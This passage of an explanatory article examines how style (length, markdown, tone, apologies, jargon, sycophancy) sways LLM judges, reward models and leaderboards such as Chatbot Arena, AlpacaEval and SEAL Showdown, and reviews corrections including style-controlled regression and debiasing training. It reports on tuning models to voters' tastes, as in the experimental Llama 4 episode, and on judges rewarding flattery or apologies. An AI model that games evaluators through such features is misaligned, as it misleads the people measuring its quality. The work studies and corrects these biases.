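Length did not explain every surprising result. All three judges also ranked Qwen3-Next-80B above the larger Qwen3-235B. The smaller model wrote longer responses, but it stayed ahead under both corrections.

### Apologies, tone and formatting

The formula contains only one style feature, length. The effect of any other feature that sways the judge can end up in θ_m and count as part of the model's strength.

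Suppose a developer adds a 60-character apology to every response, and the judge's preference for apologies raises the sum inside the logistic function by 0.5. With the invented coefficients from the worked example, 60 characters add at most tanh(60/800), or about 0.07, to the length term. The correction removes that amount and leaves the rest of the benefit. It would not remove any effect of an angry or cheerful rewrite of the same length. This matters for AlpacaEval because its default judge was the GPT-4 Turbo preview that had the strongest preference for apologetic copies in the Cohere study. However, that study tested judgments of safety, and the effect on a general comparison may be smaller.

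Controlling for length may correct only part of the judge's preference for formatting. Long responses tend to contain more headings and lists, so the length term may absorb some of that preference, but a model that uses more markdown without writing more would keep its advantage. In an example from the project's documentation, which compares two answers about how US states got their names, the judge's explanation includes bold headings as one reason for its choice. The documentation also reports that the judge in AlpacaEval's first version preferred responses with lists 69% of the time, compared with 61% for crowd workers.

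Dubois and colleagues point out that evaluators could add other features to the regression in the same way as length. Chatbot Arena later did this with human votes, as the next section explains.

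## Style and sentiment control in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks models by people's votes, so the style effects in its data reflect what human voters reward. The regression used to measure these effects can also correct an LLM judge's verdicts. The site's operators called themselves LMSYS in 2024 and LMArena in 2025, and now use the name Arena.

### The Bradley–Terry model

A model's win rate depends on which opponents it happens to face. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, allows for this by giving each competitor a strength β. The probability that model A beats model B is

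P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β_A − β_B)))

If model A's strength is 0.5 higher than model B's, A should win 62% of the time. Only differences in strength matter, so adding the same number to every model's strength doesn't change the predicted win rates.

The operators estimate the strengths by logistic regression, which finds the values with the lowest average loss over all votes. The loss for each vote is −ln(p), where p is the predicted probability of the actual result. A result predicted at 80% adds 0.22, and one predicted at 20% adds 1.61. Arena normally multiplies the strengths by 400 and adds 1,000 so that they resemble chess ratings, which does not affect the predictions.

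### Adding style to the model

In the summer of 2024, GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked surprisingly high on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, while the Claude models ranked lower than many users expected. The Interconnects newsletter post *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* suggested that Claude's style did not appeal to most voters. That August, LMSYS, which ran the leaderboard, tested the influence of style in *Does style matter?*.

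They measured four features of each response: its length in tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and its numbers of markdown headers, lists and bold elements. For each feature f, they compared the two responses by calculating

z = normalised (f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B)

Dividing the difference in token counts by their sum makes the difference proportional. Before normalisation, responses of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02, while responses of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. AlpacaEval's length correction instead treats both 20-token gaps the same.

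The regression then estimates a coefficient γ for each style feature together with the strengths of the models:

P(A beats B) = logistic( (β_A − β_B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄ )

The style coefficients are the same for all models, whereas AlpacaEval estimates a separate length effect for each one. The operators rank the models by the new values of β, which predict the winner if both responses had the same style.

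LMSYS notes that the formula can take other features, such as common words associated with refusals. An evaluator who suspects that a judge favours apologies could therefore add a feature for them.

### A model that loses first place

In this invented example, model A is terse and model B is wordy. They are compared 1,000 times, with no ties. The length feature z is 1 when B's response is longer and 0 when the lengths are equal.

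| Comparisons | Number | B wins | B's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's response is longer | 800 | 480 | 60% |
| Equal length | 200 | 90 | 45% |
| All | 1,000 | 570 | 57% |

Without style control, B's strength relative to A is ln(570/430) = 0.28, so B ranks first. With the length feature, B's relative strength is based on the comparisons at equal length and falls to ln(90/110) = −0.20, so B ranks below A. When B's response is longer, its log-odds of winning are ln(480/320) = 0.41, so the length coefficient is 0.41 − (−0.20) = 0.61.

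The 200 comparisons at equal length make this calculation possible. If B's responses were always longer by the same proportion, a regression on these votes alone could not separate B's strength from the effect of length. Chatbot Arena has many models whose responses vary in length from prompt to prompt, so its regression can also use votes on other pairs.

### The results of August 2024

LMSYS fitted the regression with all four features, with the markdown features alone and with length alone.

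| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length had by far the largest coefficient. Between two equally strong models, a one-unit increase in the normalised length feature raises the probability of winning from 50% to 56.2%, while a one-unit increase in the list feature raises it to only 50.8%.

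The coefficient for lists fell from 0.111 to 0.031 once the regression also included length. Long responses tend to contain more lists, so much of the apparent preference for lists was probably a preference for long responses.

The next table shows some models' overall ranks with each kind of control. Models with similar scores can share a rank.

| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
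|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Grok-2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (August 2024) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Five of these models tied for sixth place before the correction and ranked between 4th and 18th after it. The top of the ranking changed little, with a version of ChatGPT first and Gemini 1.5 Pro second under every kind of control.

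Claude 3 Opus gained more from the markdown control than from the length control, even though length had the larger coefficient. A control's effect on a model also depends on how much the model's style differs from its opponents', and Opus probably used less markdown than they did.

LMSYS writes that Llama 3.1 405B rose "substantially", but it still ranked 6th overall with both controls. On a separate leaderboard for difficult prompts, it rose only from 4th to 3rd, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th and GPT-4o mini fell from 4th to 11th.

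### Emoji and sentiment

By 2025, many new models wrote in a more emotional style. That April, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added the number of emoji and five categories of tone to the regression. Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled the chatbot's tone in each conversation as very negative, negative, neutral, positive or very positive. LMArena instructed it to ignore the user's messages and the subject of the conversation.

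| Feature | With length and markdown | Emoji and tone only |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.238 | – |
| Headers | 0.029 | – |
| Lists | 0.020 | – |
| Bold | 0.014 | – |
| Emoji | −0.004 | −0.005 |
| Very negative | −0.003 | 0.001 |
| Negative | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Neutral | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Positive | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Very positive | 0.029 | 0.042 |

Length still had the largest coefficient by far. A positive tone was associated with more wins, and a neutral or negative tone with fewer. The coefficient for emoji was close to zero, so they don't seem to win votes by themselves, although cheerful responses may contain more of them. LMArena gives no margins of error, and differences between the smaller coefficients may be due to chance.

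With the new controls, the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick and xAI's Grok-3 fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose.

LMArena also calculated how often one tone beat another. Very positive responses won 78% of comparisons with negative ones and 64% with neutral ones. But very negative responses beat neutral ones 54% of the time and negative ones 65%. LMArena suggests that very negative responses did well because some users asked for an insult, for example with "Roast me". Negative responses lost 64% of their comparisons with neutral ones. This contradicts LMArena's conclusion that users prefer emotional responses to neutral ones whether the emotion is positive or negative, though only for the negative category.

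These win rates do not adjust for the strength of the models, and a response's tone can vary with its quality. In LMArena's example of a negative tone, a user asks how many sisters Sally has if each of her three brothers has two sisters. The chatbot complains that the user did not need to say that Sally is a girl, and answers seven instead of one. A user might vote against this response because the answer is wrong, not because of its tone.

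The preference for cheerful responses contrasts with the results of the CALM tests, where LLM judges were less likely to choose the better answer when it was rewritten to sound cheerful. However, those tests used maths and science questions, where cheerfulness is more out of place than in ordinary conversation.

### The experimental Llama 4 model

In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 models caused a dispute about what the leaderboard was ranking. Meta had entered a version, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, that differed from the one it released to the public. In a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators said that Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the model, promised to add the public version to the leaderboard and changed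 their policies.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said on a podcast that the released version ranked lower because it had no such tuning. Willison also quotes these remarks.

The episode showed that a developer can tune a model to the tastes of Arena voters, and that the resulting rank may be a poor measure of the model people can actually use. The experimental model's fall under sentiment control suggests that style was part of its appeal, but does not show how large a part, because the two versions may also have differed in other ways. A developer could also tune a model towards something the regression does not measure, such as humour.

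A few weeks later, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) raised wider concerns about private testing and the selective publication of scores. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, attributes the paper to researchers at Cohere Labs, AI2, Princeton, Stanford and other institutions. The paper found that companies with more public models and more comparisons tended to have higher top scores. Arena disputed some of the paper's figures. For example, it put the share of open models on the leaderboard at 40.9%, compared with the paper's 8.8%.

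Style control cannot correct for selective publication. If a company tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best score, some of that score will be luck, whatever the style of the responses.

### When style control became the default

Style control began as an optional view and later became the default for ordinary chat, probably by mid-July 2025. The operators do not seem to have announced the date. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, they have logged every change to the leaderboard's method since July 2025, but Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* has no entry for the switch to style control by default.

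The switch seems to have happened by August 26, 2025. In an entry from that day, the operators said that style affects votes differently in search than in ordinary chat, so the search leaderboard would default to the plain Bradley–Terry model while they studied the difference.

In May 2026, Arena corrected for two other influences in the same way, by adding a feature for each to the regression. It had begun turning some ordinary conversations into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. In these comparisons, voters favoured the response on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies.

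### Style control for an LLM judge

The regression works the same way if the outcomes come from an LLM judge. A style-controlled leaderboard for *Arena-Hard-Auto*, the benchmark Feuer and colleagues used in their study of judging criteria, came out soon after Chatbot Arena's. The benchmark's judge gives one of five verdicts on each pair, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto*.

When an LLM judge replaces human voters, the style coefficients describe the judge's preferences. An evaluator could fit the same features to human and LLM verdicts on the same responses, then compare the coefficients to see which features the judge rewards more than people do.

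But controls for length and markdown do not remove other preferences, such as the strong dislike of sarcasm that Feuer and colleagues found with this benchmark.

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) also extend the Bradley–Terry model in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, adding a parameter for each judge's reliability and estimating it together with the models' strengths. They warn that treating all judges as equally reliable can bias a ranking, and that more data can then make the wrong result look more certain. But because their method has no correct answers to check against, a judge that prefers long responses could look especially reliable if most of the other judges prefer them too.

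Arena voters' preferences may also influence automatic judges more directly. According to its *Product Changelog*, Arena launched AutoEvals in July 2026, which rank models using reward models based on millions of its users' preferences. Without a correction for style, such reward models could also learn the voters' preference for longer responses.

### SEAL Showdown and loading time

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, launched a similar leaderboard in September 2025. According to its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), users of the company's chat application sometimes receive two responses in the middle of a conversation, one from the model they are already using and one from a hidden opponent. They can choose the left response, the right one, "both good" or "both bad", and the regression counts both kinds of tie as half a win.

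The voters again preferred longer responses. A response won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other, but 20% when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. Responses with richer formatting also won more often.

Scale controls for differences in length, number of markdown elements and loading time. It also adds a term for the model the user was already talking to. The table shows how some ranks changed.

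| Model | No control | Loading time | Length | Markdown | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The two Gemini models wrote the longest responses and lost the most from the length control. The markdown control helped OpenAI's o3, whose responses often reached users without proper formatting because of how the model's interface returned them. This is a good use of style control, since a developer could easily fix the formatting in a finished product.

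Loading time is harder to justify as a style feature. Slower responses won more often, and Scale suggests that users may take a longer wait as a sign of more careful thought, but acknowledges that a factor it did not measure could explain the result. That factor could be quality, since models with extended thinking are slower because they work through a problem before answering, and Scale found that thinking helped on difficult prompts. Controlling for loading time may therefore remove some of the benefit of thinking.

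### When style is part of quality

Any regression control for style can also remove differences in quality, because a good response may help the reader partly through its style. This is the main objection to AlpacaEval's length correction.

In the invented example above, suppose B writes more only when a question needs a worked explanation, and voters choose its longer responses because the explanation is useful. B then deserves its 60% win rate in those comparisons, but the regression would still produce a length coefficient of 0.61 and rank B below A. The result would be the same if B had padded its responses and voters had mistaken the padding for effort, because the votes and token counts would be identical.

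LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is "still observational" and that length may vary with quality in ways the regression does not measure. Its example is a reasoning question, where a step-by-step explanation can make a response both longer and better. Hu and colleagues found a likely case of the same problem in AlpacaEval, where the length correction seemed to remove a real improvement.

The regression also applies one average coefficient to every kind of request. Arena treats search separately, which shows that style's effects can differ enough between kinds of request to matter.

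The ranking also does not control for features that nobody has measured, which included tone until 2025. Controlling for more features does not necessarily make the ranking a better measure of quality, because each added feature may be useful to readers. LMArena gives the same warning about sentiment, noting that positive responses may also be better ones.

The site could get clearer answers from a controlled experiment, for instance by randomly converting some responses to plain text before users see them. LMSYS planned randomised trials of length and markdown in 2024. Even a successful trial would not show whether voters are right to prefer the formatted version.

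As with the length correction, which ranking to use depends on the purpose. For example, a developer who plans to give the model detailed formatting instructions may prefer the corrected ranking.

### Differences between users

Both rankings average over many voters, who may want different things. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) calculated a separate ranking for each of 115 Chatbot Arena users and compared it with the overall ranking. It used an early public dataset with 20 models and 13,383 users, and included only people who had voted at least 25 times.

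The correlation between a user's ranking and the overall one averaged 0.04 with the Bradley–Terry model, and was below 0.1 for 57% of users. The average was 0.43 with Elo ratings, which change a little after each vote. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that an overall leaderboard is actively misleading for most users who want to choose a model.

That conclusion is too strong for the data. Twenty models form 190 possible pairs, but these users submitted only 59 different prompts on average. A personal ranking based on so few votes would be very uncertain even if everyone had the same taste. Bradley–Terry estimates are especially unstable, because a model that wins its only two comparisons can receive an extremely high strength. An Elo rating changes by at most 32 points per vote in this study, so a few votes cannot move it as far. The gap between 0.04 and 0.43, computed from the same votes,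 suggests much of the disagreement is noise.

A better test would draw small random samples from all the votes and compare their rankings with the overall ranking in the same way. If these samples also had correlations near 0.04, the result would not be evidence of differences in taste.

Gârbacea and colleagues also tried to predict each user's ranking from the topics and writing style of that user's prompts. This reduced the error by 35% for Elo ratings and 12% for Bradley–Terry strengths, compared with predicting the average ranking for everyone. But they used the same 18 users both to choose the design of their prediction models and to test them, and so small a sample was the only test, so the improvement may be smaller for new users. They did not examine whether users differ in their taste for long or formatted responses, which would be the most useful thing to know for style control.

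## Training judges and reward models to ignore style

Developers can train a judge to give style less weight. Other methods, such as swapping the order of two responses, telling the judge to discount style and adjusting the win rate afterwards, leave the judge unchanged. Training also works for reward models, whose preference for style can spread to other models trained on their scores.

### How preference labels teach a shortcut

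A reward model learns from pairs in which people have chosen one response and rejected the other. If r is the score it gives a response, training reduces

loss = −ln( logistic( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ) )

The loss is low when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one. The formula contains nothing about why people chose it.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025) examined 2,500 pairs of responses from Skywork, a preference dataset used to train many openly available reward models. When only one response in a pair used a list, annotators had chosen that response 65.5% of the time. A reward model that ignores everything else about the responses can lower its average loss on these pairs from 0.693, the value for guessing, to 0.644 by adding ln(0.655/0.345), or about 0.64 points, to the score of every response with a list. The loss falls by the same amount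 whether the annotators liked lists or the better responses happened to contain them.

An LLM judge that learns to reproduce such labels has the same incentive.

### An audit of emotion descriptions

*Style over Substance: A Shortcut Audit of Emotion-Description Preference Evaluation* (Yang et al., July 2026) examines a shortcut in EmoPrefer, a dataset in which people watch a video clip and choose the more accurate of two descriptions of the emotions in it. Seven AI systems wrote the descriptions, and each pair comes from two different systems. The newer version of the dataset has 1,625 pairs, excluding ties.

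The researchers compared trained judges with simple predictors that were given neither the descriptions nor the video. One used only the lengths of the two descriptions and which systems had written them. The table gives weighted F1 scores, which here are close to the percentage of correct answers.

| Predictor | All 1,625 pairs | 552 conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Length only | 56.1 | 18.8 |
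| Generating system only | 65.5 | 6.5 |
| Length and generating system | 65.8 | 9.8 |
| Trained text judge | 66.5 | 20.4 |
| Trained judge with video and sound | 66.8 | 27.5 |

The trained judges did no better, within the margin of error, than the predictor that used length and the system's identity. The judges did not receive the systems' names, but they could infer them from the writing. A simple classifier that counts words identified the system correctly 99.5% of the time.

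Knowing which system wrote a description helps predict the human label because the systems' win rates range from 32% to 79%. A rule that always picks the system with the higher win rate agrees with the human label on 66% of the pairs. In the other 552 pairs, called conflicting, people preferred the description from the system with the lower win rate. Trained judges chose the system with the higher win rate in 63% to 80% of these conflicting pairs.

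Yang and colleagues conclude that a judge can reach the current scores without checking either description against the video. Low scores on the conflicting pairs don't prove the stronger claim that the judges ignored the content. A system with a high win rate may describe emotions better, and each label comes from a single annotator. If the usually stronger system did write the better description, a mistaken label puts the pair in the conflicting group.

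The labels in this dataset are not the only source of the preference either. Qwen2.5-Omni, which had not been trained on them, scored 64.3 on all pairs and chose the usual winner in 64% of the conflicting ones, so its earlier training must have given it a similar preference.

### Penalising the shortcut

The researchers then tried to remove the shortcut with a method based on ODIN, an earlier technique for separating length from quality in reward models. Their reward model adds three partial scores for each description: one for content (C), one for length (L) and one for the generating system (G). During training, it also has to reduce a decorrelation penalty,

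penalty = |ρ(C, length)| + |ρ(C, win rate)| − ρ(L, length) − ρ(G, win rate)

where ρ is a correlation and "win rate" is the usual win rate of the system that wrote the description. The first two terms push the content score away from length and win rate. The last two encourage the other scores to absorb them. After training, the researchers discard L and G and judge by C alone.

| Reward model | All pairs | Conflicting pairs |
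|---|---|---|
| Text, no penalty | 61.3 | 26.6 |
| Text, with penalty | 50.5 | 52.9 |
| Video and sound, no penalty | 58.2 | 32.7 |
| Video and sound, with penalty | 46.2 | 58.4 |

The penalty removed the shortcut from the text model, whose content score correlated below 0.1 with both length and win rate, but the model's accuracy was then close to chance. The version with video and sound overcorrected and tended to pick the usually weaker system, which explains its score of 58.4 on the conflicting pairs.

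The result may be near chance because the model never learned anything about content, or because the penalty removed real differences in quality between the systems along with the differences in style. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility, but the experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

### Flattery, fluff and fog

Another approach changes the training data so that the shortcut stops working. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested it on five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) and vagueness. In their example of jargon, a remark about healthy blood pressure becomes one about "hemodynamic homeostasis".

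They first measured the preferences of existing models with counterfactual pairs. GPT-4o rewrote a response to add one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Each pair consists of these two rewrites and excludes the original response, so any general effect of GPT-4o's rewriting is present in both versions.

The method does not guarantee that only the style differs. In the published example for length, the longer text adds facts, such as a recommended 30 minutes of exercise a day. The vague versions leave out detail that a reader may need, so vagueness is a flaw in content as well as a feature of style. The appendix also gives the same instruction for removing structure as for removing flattery. Unless this is a copying error, the "unstructured" responses may have kept some of their structure.

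Three people judged each of 100 pairs for each feature, and the majority decided. Crowd workers judged the pairs for four features, and the researchers judged those for vagueness, which involved technical questions. The table compares people's judgments with those of four reward models trained on Skywork data. The last two columns show the change after further training, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals for the change in disagreement.

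| Feature | Reward models prefer altered version | People prefer it | Change in models' preference | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | 89.5% | about the same | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Sycophancy | slightly less than people | about 50% | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
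| Vagueness | about 61% | much less often | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

People liked lists as much as the reward models did, so the models' strong preference for structure was not an error when measured against human preferences. People and reward models differed most clearly on length, jargon and vagueness. Three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) differed from the reward models on sycophancy, choosing the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time.

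### One training pair, step by step

To correct the reward models, the researchers looked for Skywork pairs in which neither response had the feature, then had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response only. The following invented example uses jargon.

Someone asks about the benefits of exercise. The chosen response names three benefits and explains each one in plain words. The rejected response says only that exercise is healthy. GPT-4o rewrites the rejected response as "Physical activity confers salutary physiological effects", which is no more informative. The new training pair keeps the chosen response and replaces the rejected one with this rewrite.

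Suppose the reward model gives the chosen response 2.0 points, the plain rejected response 1.2 and the version with jargon 2.3. On the original pair, it gives the right winner a probability of logistic(0.8), or 69%, and the loss is 0.37. On the new pair, where the jargon version replaces the plain one, the probability is logistic(−0.3), or 43%, and the loss is 0.85. Training therefore changes the model more on the new pair, and one way to reduce the loss is to stop giving points for jargon.

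The researchers used between 500 and 1,000 such pairs per feature. On average, disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the gap between the models' and people's preference rates fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. A single model trained on length, jargon and vagueness together improved on all three features.

The fall in disagreement with people comes almost entirely from jargon and vagueness. After training, the models chose the longer version much less often, at a rate closer to people's, but their disagreement with people over length hardly fell. They may now reject the longer version in some pairs where people prefer it, which would bring the average rates closer without making the individual choices agree.

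For structure, training moved the models away from human preferences, because people liked the lists. This kind of overcorrection is likely because the added feature always appears in the losing response of a training pair, so a model can reduce its loss by penalising the feature as well as by ignoring it. The researchers added 250 ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena for structure and jargon to keep the data closer to normal use, but added none for length, vagueness or sycophancy.

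### JudgeBiasBench

JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark from March 2026, covers more features and tests both LLM judges and reward models. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, sort twelve biases into four groups:

| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Superficial quality | Length, cited authority, attractive formatting, assertiveness, sycophancy, emotional tone, concrete detail |
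| Context | A claimed majority opinion, a "wait, let me think" remark between the responses |
| Presentation | Position |
| Diversity | Statements of the author's gender or race |

Each bias test started with 500 human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset. For features of superficial quality, Gemini 2.0 Flash added the feature to the worse response and removed or weakened it in the better one. For gender and race, a statement of identity was placed before the better response. In every test except the one for length, the worse response could be at most twice as long as the better one, which limits the influence of length but does not make the lengths equal.

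Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged the edited pairs for superficial quality and diversity, and the researchers kept only those where it agreed with the human label. This removes pairs in which the edit changed which response was better, but also pairs in which the feature misled Gemini, so the benchmark may be too easy for judges with similar weaknesses. Two annotators checked a sample of 100 pairs and found that the originally better response was still better in 97.

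The main measure is the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong after the edit. If a judge gets 80 of 100 pairs right and the edit makes 20 of those 80 wrong, the result is 25%. The researchers tested eleven LLM judges and seven reward models. The table shows some of them, with two reward models at the bottom.

| Judge | All biases tested | Length | Formatting | Assertiveness | Emotional tone |
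|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.2% | 11.2% | 22.1% | 5.9% | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.8% | 22.5% | 17.6% | 11.6% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 12.3% | 30.5% | 13.7% | 10.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.2% | 66.0% | 41.1% | 35.3% | 22.3% |
| Prometheus 7B | 42.4% | 51.2% | 53.2% | 68.4% | 51.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 11.4% | 15.5% | 20.4% | 6.3% | 4.7% |
| GRM (Llama 3 8B) | 23.0% | 21.4% | 50.2% | 28.1% | 12.4% |

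Prometheus, a model trained specifically as a judge, was the most easily misled, so specialised training on ordinary preference data does not protect a judge from being swayed by style.

The low figures for emotional tone are consistent with the CALM tests, where changing the tone reversed many verdicts only when the change was made to the better answer. JudgeBiasBench adds emotion to the worse response, so a judge biased against emotional writing can score well on this test.

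The measure also counts verdicts that change at random. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong but 291 from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by only 2 points. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the counts were 1,087 and 118, so the edits caused most of its new errors.

### Training against twelve biases

For training, Zhou, Huang and colleagues used a different preference dataset. GPT-4o wrote additional rejected responses that contained subtle mistakes and displayed a feature such as assertiveness. It then checked whether the chosen response was still better, and the 11.9% of new examples that failed this check were removed.

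The LLM judges were trained in two stages. The first stage trained them to imitate examples of GPT-4o's reasoning, with 100 examples per bias. The second stage used reinforcement learning. The judge wrote four attempts at each comparison, and each attempt earned 1 point for the right verdict and lost half a point for a wrong format. Training then made the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

Reward models learned by comparing one chosen response with several rejected ones at once. With s as the score and τ = 0.5, the loss is

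loss = −ln( e^(s(chosen)/τ) / sum of e^(s/τ) over the chosen and all rejected responses )

If the chosen response scores 2.0, the ordinary rejected response 1.0 and an assertive wrong response 1.8, the loss is 0.59. Lowering the assertive response's score to 1.0 reduces the loss to 0.24.

The next table compares this training with ordinary training on data without the added examples. The last three columns are general benchmarks for judges.

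| Model | Added examples | Correct verdicts reversed | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, edited pairs | RewardBench | JudgeBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, LLM judge | No | 20.7% | 73.1% | 64.9% | 80.4% | 53.4% | 61.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LLM judge | Yes | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% | 79.7% | 49.7% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reward model | No | 33.3% | 77.0% | 56.9% | 89.9% | 60.9% | 69.8% |
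| Qwen2.5-7B, reward model | Yes | 12.2% | 75.5% | 80.5% | 90.6% | 58.3% | 71.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reward model | No | 31.2% | 79.8% | 60.0% | 89.4% | 60.6% | 67.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reward model | Yes | 9.3% | 77.2% | 83.7% | 89.9% | 56.6% | 70.1% |

The training cut the share of reversed verdicts by 48% to 70%, but it also lowered accuracy on the original pairs by 1 to 3 points and JudgeBench scores by 3 to 4 points. Scores on another general benchmark changed by less than a point.

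However, all three models became more accurate on the edited pairs than on the original ones. A judge that ignored the added features should do about equally well on both. The models most likely learned to treat features such as confident wording or neat formatting as signs of a worse response. This is usually correct in this benchmark, because the features appear in the worse response in both the training and test data. A judge that learned this would make mistakes when the better response is the confident one.

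The results on RM-Bench, where the correct response is sometimes the more elaborate one, are some evidence against this explanation. Both reward models improved on that benchmark, although the LLM judge got worse.

Most of the benefit came from the added examples, not the new loss function. Training on these examples with an older loss that compares two responses at a time reduced the Qwen reward model's reversals from 33.3% to 14.4%. The LLM judge did best with one pair with an added feature for every four ordinary pairs. Using equal numbers lowered its RewardBench score from 79.7% to 75.2% and did not reduce reversals any further.

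### What happens inside a judge

These methods treat the judge as a black box. *Inside the Unfair Judge*, from July 2026, examines the judge's internal calculations. In its experiments, seven judges scored single answers from 1 to 10, with and without cues such as a note that most reviewers found the answer unhelpful. On Llama 3.1 8B, such negative notes lowered the average score by 1.56 points, while a dramatic, negative tone lowered it by only 0.07. Human raters saw no meaningful difference in quality with either cue.

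A language model processes text in layers, and after each layer its internal state is a list of thousands of numbers. The researchers recorded this state just before the judge scored the original answer and just before it scored the version with the cue. The difference between the two shows what the cue changed. Across many answers, the differences for one cue pointed in similar directions, and the pattern was clearer in later layers.

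If this direction causes the lower score, then changing the state directly should have the same effect as adding the cue. The researchers calculated

new state = old state + α × direction

A positive α adds the effect of the cue, and a negative α removes it. As a simplified example, if the judge's state had only two numbers, an answer might produce (2, 1) without the reviewers' note and (2, 4) with it. The direction of the cue is (0, 1). Adding 3 × (0, 1) to the first state makes the judge act as if it had read the note, and subtracting it from the second makes the judge act as if the note were absent.

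For the three negative cues that the researchers chose for this test, adding a cue's direction lowered the scores of unedited answers, and subtracting it brought the scores of edited answers back close to their original level. A random direction of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect. The direction for a different cue had an intermediate effect, so the cues seem to share part of the mechanism.

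Subtracting the direction from the model's internal state can therefore reduce the bias, but the researchers present this as a test of cause and effect, not as a practical correction. They tested it on answers whose scores had already fallen by at least 2 points because of a known cue. In ordinary use, a developer would not know which answers need correcting, and subtracting the direction from an unaffected answer could introduce a new error. The right strength of subtraction also varied greatly between cues. The method requires access to the model's internal state, which companies do not provide for most commercial judges.

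The signal may be more useful as a warning. A simple predictor based on it estimated which scores a cue would lower by at least a point. On three sets of questions not used in its training, the predictor rated an affected answer as more at risk than an unaffected one 82% of the time. A language model given only the text did so about 63% of the time.

### Cues outside the training set

All the corrections in this section require the developer to name the unwanted features in advance. Zhou, Huang and colleagues trained and tested on the same twelve biases, so their results don't show whether a judge also becomes more resistant to other biases. They also compared their method with OffsetBias, an earlier training set of attractive but wrong responses that doesn't target particular features. Training on OffsetBias reduced the Qwen reward model's reversals only from 33.3% to 29.6%, which suggests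 that training has a limited effect on biases it doesn't target.

None of these studies trained a judge or reward model to ignore apologies. The emotion audit penalised length and the identity of the generating system. Neither the five features in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* nor the twelve in JudgeBiasBench include apologies. The closest features are emotional tone and sycophancy, but neither includes a false claim to have refused. The interpretability study did not test apologies.

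A developer could adapt the method to safety judges by adding an apology to the harmful response in a labelled pair and keeping the label. But if the developer added apologies only to harmful responses, the judge might learn to treat an apology as a sign of harm. It would then mark down models that apologise in most of their refusals, such as GPT-4o. To avoid this, the developer would need to add the same apology to safe responses equally often, so that it no longer predicts the label and the judge has to rely on the rest of the text.
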